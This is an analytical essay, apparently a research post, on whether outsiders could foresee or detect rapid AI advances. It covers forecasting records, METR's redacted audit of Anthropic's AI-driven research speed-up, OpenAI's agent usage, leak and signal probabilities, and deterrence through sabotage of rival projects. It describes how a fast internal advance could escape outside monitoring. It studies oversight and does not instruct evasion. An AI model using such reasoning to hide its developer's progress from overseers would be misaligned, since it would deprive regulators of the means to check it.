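This is weak evidence of what the agencies had expected. Axios gives neither the earlier estimate nor its date, so readers can't tell whether the agencies were wrong by a month or a year. The officials were also explaining the urgency of a public warning, which gave them a reason to stress how fast rivals were moving. Their account is more credible because officials don't often volunteer that their side misjudged something, and because the March threat assessment gave no sign that a narrow gap was expected.

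The claim about Japan is weaker still. Axios' example is Fugu Ultra, a product from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models. Sakana said it could match Anthropic's Mythos by using American companies' models interchangeably. If so, agencies may have underestimated what developers can do by combining existing models well. But Fugu Ultra isn't evidence of whether a Japanese company could train a frontier model.

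The same article quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, saying the Chinese might "have things privately that are really, really good." K3 came out within a month. But Stamos named no developer, ability or rate of progress, and almost any strong Chinese model would have seemed to prove him right, so he gets no credit for predicting K3.

### OpenAI's mathematics model

The main public clues to OpenAI's mathematics model came from OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published a disproof, found while it was evaluating an unreleased model, of a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed on August 1, with ten results on long-standing open problems. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million prizes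 each.

On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger collection from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie.

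Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected astonished responses from mathematicians over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the zeta function result was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had used a favorite technique of his, and two papers that developed it, to solve two problems that had almost nothing else in common.

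Outsiders had seen the ten August results but disagreed about what they meant. De Neufville (2026) interpreted them well in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. On August 22 he wrote that language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics, and he gave this as a reason for abandoning his earlier view that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. He identified this ability 45 days before the October release, though he didn't predict so many results.

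theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians on September 2, was less impressed. The post repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of about 2%, and commented that this looked much less shiny than solving a chosen problem to order.

A low success rate matters much less for a company that can cheaply try thousands of problems than for a human mathematician, who may spend years on each one. Even if the rumor was accurate and the model had not improved, 4,000 attempts would have produced about 80 results. The actual rate in October was 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%. Outsiders could also have overestimated the number of results, because an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, which would have meant 1,800 solutions.

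The attempts were cheap. OpenAI said the average result took as much computing as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly into $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and no estimate of OpenAI's chips or cloud bills is precise enough to show spending on that scale. Leech and colleagues think the zeta function result took far more computing than the average.

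A few people had predicted something like this much earlier. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt named the ability about 15 months ahead. One correct bold forecast doesn't show that he is a reliable guide, but it was far closer than the expert consensus. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize.

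OpenAI has not said when the model first had these skills. It was still preparing the model for release on October 6, so outsiders could not test it or work out how long OpenAI had been using it internally.

### How forecasters did

Todd's October 2026 article compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

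Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
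| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters did. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, so all three groups underestimated the result by even more than he did. He says the results fell within his stated ranges for three of his formal forecasts, and that progress was much faster than he predicted for the other two.

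These misses are less damning than they look because they share a cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many forecasters did the same, one mistake affected every question in the table, and the misses should count as closer to one error than six.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says there have been none. Not everyone underestimated AI progress. Overall progress has been only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

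Company leaders' good forecasting record complicates outside monitoring. They could see unreleased models and research plans that outsiders could not, but they also had an interest in impressing investors, so many outsiders reasonably discounted what they said. Todd's evidence suggests that the right discount was to multiply the leaders' predicted timelines by up to three, a much smaller adjustment than superforecasters in effect made.

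### Trend lines against judgment

In most of these examples, extending a recent trend would have done better than expert opinion. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who trusted straight lines on logarithmic charts built an excellent record of predicting AI's abilities, even when their predictions sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then become agents, and it put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Its political and cultural forecasts were mostly wrong.

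AI's skill at forecasting is another case. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, changed his mind in August 2026. By then, a research institute had found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its benchmark, and agents held five of the top ten places in a public tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the tournament's rankings are public.

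Trend lines still require judgment, because someone has to choose where to start. At the end of 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, or 24% counting the version of o3 that OpenAI had just announced but not released. A year later it was 40.7%. If the odds of solving a problem were assumed to keep growing at the same rate for nine more months, starting the line at 2% would give a forecast of about 91% for September 2026, and starting it at 24% would give about 55%. The actual figure was 94%, so including the latest result would have made the forecast much less accurate.

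Todd describes a related mistake in his own early forecasts. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, but when a score is growing exponentially, it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who make this error will underestimate progress on a benchmark most just before its scores rise quickly.

A good trend line can show the pace of progress, but not which company will make the next advance or what new skill will come with it. FrontierMath scores showed that models were getting very good at hard problems with known answers. Todd overestimated the gap between that and solving problems nobody had solved, and he could not have learned this from the scores. Specialists who knew the companies picked out DeepSeek and Moonshot months ahead, which was not possible from the trend lines.

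### Lead times

Lead times here run to the day on which the developer released the model or announced its results.

| Advance | Earlier statement | What it named | Lead time | What governments or experts expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | Jack Clark, by July 2024 | Developer | About 6 months | Senior US officials professed surprise |
| | ChinaTalk, by December 31, 2024 | Developer and ability | At least 20 days | |
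| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 | Leaked Anthropic draft, March 26, 2026 | Developer and ability | 12 days, but 30 days after internal use began | US agencies: AI had the "potential" to influence cyber operations |
| Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | Recorded Future, May 2025 | Pace | About 14 months | Chinese models 6–12 months behind |
| | CAISI, December 12, 2025 | Developer | 7 months | |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, October 6, 2026 | Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | Ability | About 15 months | AI researchers' median date: about 2054 |
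| | de Neufville, August 22, 2026 | Ability | 45 days, but an unknown time after internal use began | |

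## Whether a fast advance inside a company would show from outside

Outsiders could notice DeepSeek R1, Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's mathematics model because the developers eventually released or announced them. If a company finds a faster way to improve its models and keeps it private, outsiders have much less to observe. The best evidence of what such an advance looks like comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and from figures OpenAI has published about its own research.

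### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, did the work between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they also learned when models became available to most employees. Those dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which outsiders can't do. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

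Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear, gradable result) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised them.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A reader with only the AECI scores could reasonably doubt that Anthropic had sped up much.

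METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas.

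Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Midway through that work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work.

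METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

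In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

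The August report gave outsiders the right direction but too low a number. Anthropic was more candid when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a filing in which the company said it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. The company said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

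### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI published two sets of figures in 2026, the first in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, AI agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

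OpenAI published an update with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's use had reached $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models.

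These figures measure activity better than progress. OpenAI expects overall research to speed up less than such numbers suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention.

Outside estimates can also look too high when compared with data from inside a company. Naam found that between June and October, the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle in real work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from public benchmarks implied.

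### Which of these facts outsiders already had

The speed-up at Anthropic was partly visible from outside. In a post after METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ordinary Epoch index, without internal data, shows Anthropic's pace roughly doubling in late 2025. OpenAI's pace had roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

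The cause matters because a new kind of training may raise the pace once and leave it there, whereas if AI is doing the research, each better model could speed up work on the next. METR agrees that other factors contributed in late 2025, but its reasons for thinking that AI had since become the main cause are redacted. Outsiders could see roughly how much faster Anthropic was moving, but could not tell why.

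The size of the speed-up was also uncertain. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and preferred a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before.

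Informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these trends closely, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Revenue growth was a misleading sign of acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

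Outsiders can also use a company's published counts of computer code to guess how much faster its researchers are working. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried this with Anthropic's figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with the result. Readers questioned how to treat work other than coding. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code. The method also depends on the company publishing its counts.

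Outsiders had no independent way to learn most of the rest, including the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete and the role of training compute at Anthropic.

### A better method on the same chips

Suppose a developer with a million H100-equivalents uses AI agents to search for better training methods, and in March the agents find several. The company's pace of progress doubles, but it buys no new chips and plans no release before September.

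Such a change can require a great deal of extra research. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and the total doubles from two units to four while compute growth stays the same, methods must contribute three units, improving three times as fast as before.

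Researchers find better methods by combining their own labor with compute for experiments. If both matter equally, then in a simple economic model:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates four to nine times as much under a range of assumptions, then suggests about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

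Ten times the research labor would normally mean thousands of new employees, with job advertisements and office leases. Agents need only chips, and perhaps not many. Say that 1,000 researchers each use $5,000 of AI a day at list prices. At $2 an hour for an H100-equivalent, the same money would rent:

(1,000 × 5,000) / (2 × 24) ≈ 104,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 6% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and the true figure would be smaller because list prices include a profit margin. The 90% interval around Epoch AI's estimate is about nine times as wide as this amount, so an outsider could not detect the agents' usage from the total.

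During a fast advance inside a company, satellite images would show the same buildings and fans as before. Heat or power readings might confirm that the chips were busy, which was already likely. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Electricity readings would therefore have barely changed, despite a large change in what OpenAI was training.

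**Chip counts** would not change either. An analyst who trusted them would forecast the old pace.

**Public tests** would register nothing until the release in September, and a trend line would need still more time to show the change. Leaked scores would help less than one might expect. AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's account, so the earlier pace was about 15. A company that switched from the slower pace to the faster one would be ahead of the old trend by only:

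(29 − 15) / 12 ≈ 1.2 points

after a month. On METR's chart, what dprkay takes to be two versions of the same underlying model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. Even a reader with the company's own scores would have trouble recognizing the change in its first weeks.

**Papers and patents** would reveal nothing for months, if ever. The company has every reason to keep the method secret.

**Leaks** are probably the public's best chance of learning about a fast advance inside a company. If 500 employees know about the advance and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a reporter in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 39% in the first month and 95% within six months. If the company restricts the knowledge to 50 people, the chances fall to 5% and 26%. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but a frightening result or a threat of dismissal could easily sway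 many of them at once. A reporter might also hear only that research is going very well, which would reveal little because AI companies often say this.

Intelligence agencies could learn of the advance within days if they were already reading the right messages, though American agencies would face legal barriers if the company were American. They would also be as confused as the people they were spying on. Anthropic's researchers, for example, had every internal measurement and still disagreed about how much of their progress came from AI.

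### Signs that might remain

A company that starts to value research more may move chips to it from serving customers. If half of its compute serves customers and it moves a tenth of the total from them to research, customers lose a fifth of their share. They might notice slower answers, lower usage limits, higher prices or a delayed product. Anyone with an account can record these changes every day without the company's permission.

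But all of these signs have ordinary causes. A popular new product also makes a service slow. Customers might also notice no change, because better methods could let the company answer the same questions with fewer chips.

Heavy use of AI by the company's own staff would be a more direct sign if outsiders could see it. Willison (2026) noticed in OpenAI's September figures that daily spending per researcher rose from around $150 in late July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess was that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. This is plausible, but he could make the inference only because OpenAI published the figures, about six weeks after the rise began.

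Tighter security, a sudden end to a team's publications or the departure of safety staff might also accompany an advance. Executives' statements deserve some weight, given how well company leaders' forecasts have held up. None of these signs would show how large the advance was.

### Deterrence by mutual observation

Some strategists want states to act on such evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI), argues that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers. Because each state expects this response, none should make the attempt. The paper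 calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot reliably observe a fast advance inside a company. A threat to sabotage a project deters nobody if the other side expects to finish before anyone notices. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak here because a better training method doesn't require the special materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons need, or the detectable explosions that states have usually used to test them.

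Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence was still the best option available. A direct answer to Arnold is also that states have spies. Automating AI research takes a long time and involves many employees, thousands of AI agents and many internal messages, so a capable intelligence agency has many chances to learn of it. So far, American developers have even announced their plans to do it. China's government could learn from OpenAI's website that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

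Outsiders can detect that a project exists much more reliably than they can tell how far it has got. METR had 11 weeks of cooperation and still could not rule out any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A rival's intelligence agency would normally know less. A rule such as "we will attack if your progress doubles" is therefore unusable, since even the company may not know whether its progress has doubled. States might be able to agree on a threshold that is easier to recognize, such as letting AI agents choose and run major training experiments without human approval. An informant could report this because it is a fact about how the company works.

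An unnoticed advance can also widen the leader's margin quickly. If a rival is five months behind and the leader's pace doubles for three months, the gap grows to eight months, measured at the old pace. A state that waits for certainty may act too late for sabotage to make much difference, but if it acts early, it may attack a company that has discovered nothing. Arnold's objection seems to me the better argument as long as the advance comes from software, though it doesn't rule out deterring a company from building a giant, visible data center.

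### The false-alarm problem

The cost of acting on a weak sign is easy to underestimate. Suppose that some sign, such as a sudden cut in customers' usage limits, appears in 80% of the months when a company makes a major internal advance and in 10% of other months. Suppose also that such an advance happens in 2% of months. Then, after the sign appears:

probability of an advance = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%

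In 1,000 months there would be 20 advances. The sign would appear with 16 of them, and also in 98 months with no advance. An analyst who watched one company and raised an alarm each time the sign appeared would raise more than one alarm a year, and about six in seven would be false.

A probability of 14% is seven times the starting one. That is easily enough to justify calling the company or looking more closely at its products, but not enough to justify attacking a data center.

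A second sign with the same accuracy would raise the probability from 14% to about 57%, and a third to about 91%, but only if the signs were independent. Slow service and lower usage limits usually have the same cause, so seeing both is little better than seeing one. If the second sign is only 1.5 times as likely in a real advance as in a false alarm, the probability rises to only about 20%.

The assumption that the sign appears in 80% of real advances is also generous for an advance that needs no new chips. If the sign appeared in only 20% of real advances, an alarm would raise the probability of an advance from 2% to about 4%.

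The starting probability matters as much as the sign. If an audit had recently found that a company's research was speeding up, an analyst might put the chance of a major advance at 20% a month instead of 2%. The same sign would then raise that estimate to about 67%. Occasional audits can therefore make outside monitoring much more useful in the following months, even if the auditors publish only a rough conclusion.

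### Remedies, with and without consent

Proposals to improve monitoring differ in whether developers can refuse it and whether it would detect a better method or only the resources needed to search for one.

| Proposal | Does it need the developer's consent? | What it could show in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring by intelligence agencies | No, but US law limits its use on American companies | Chips available for research |
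| Electricity data | No, if utilities must supply it | Changes in a site's load |
| Customs data | No | Chip imports, which the advance doesn't need |
| Whistleblower channels | No, but an employee must come forward | The advance itself |
| Voluntary audits | Yes | The advance itself, apart from redactions |
| Compulsory audits and subpoenas | No | The advance itself |

IFP has called for intelligence agencies to monitor compute unilaterally, without waiting for an international agreement. This would be valuable for detecting hidden data centers or large-scale smuggling, especially in China, where public estimates are poor. If a company advanced through a better algorithm, monitoring its compute would mainly help agencies estimate the maximum number of agents and experiments it could run.

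Electricity data could add a little more. Customer demand tends to vary with the time of day, while a long training run draws steadier power, so a flatter daily pattern might suggest that a company had moved chips to research. But companies can fill quiet hours with experiments, and OpenAI's switch between models in August shows how much can change while total use stays level. Governments could require utilities to report hourly figures for large sites without asking the tenants. Customs records help count chips in countries that import them, but they are almost useless for detecting a fast advance inside a company.

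Whistleblower channels would need legal protection that covers reports of a lawful advance, and an office with enough technical staff to understand them.

Audits have produced the best evidence so far, but on the developer's terms. Anthropic could decline individual requests and chose what readers saw, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. Chan and Huamani report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both support placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies. OpenAI also says the law should require developers, including OpenAI, to publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement. Without such a law, a company can withdraw its support when an audit would matter most.

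Congress could see what METR saw without passing new legislation. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's consent. A committee would know what to ask for, because METR has published a list of the kinds of evidence it saw and could not describe. The committee could review the material in private, which would address much of the company's concern about helping competitors. The subpoena would cover only one company at one date, so it would not provide continuous monitoring.
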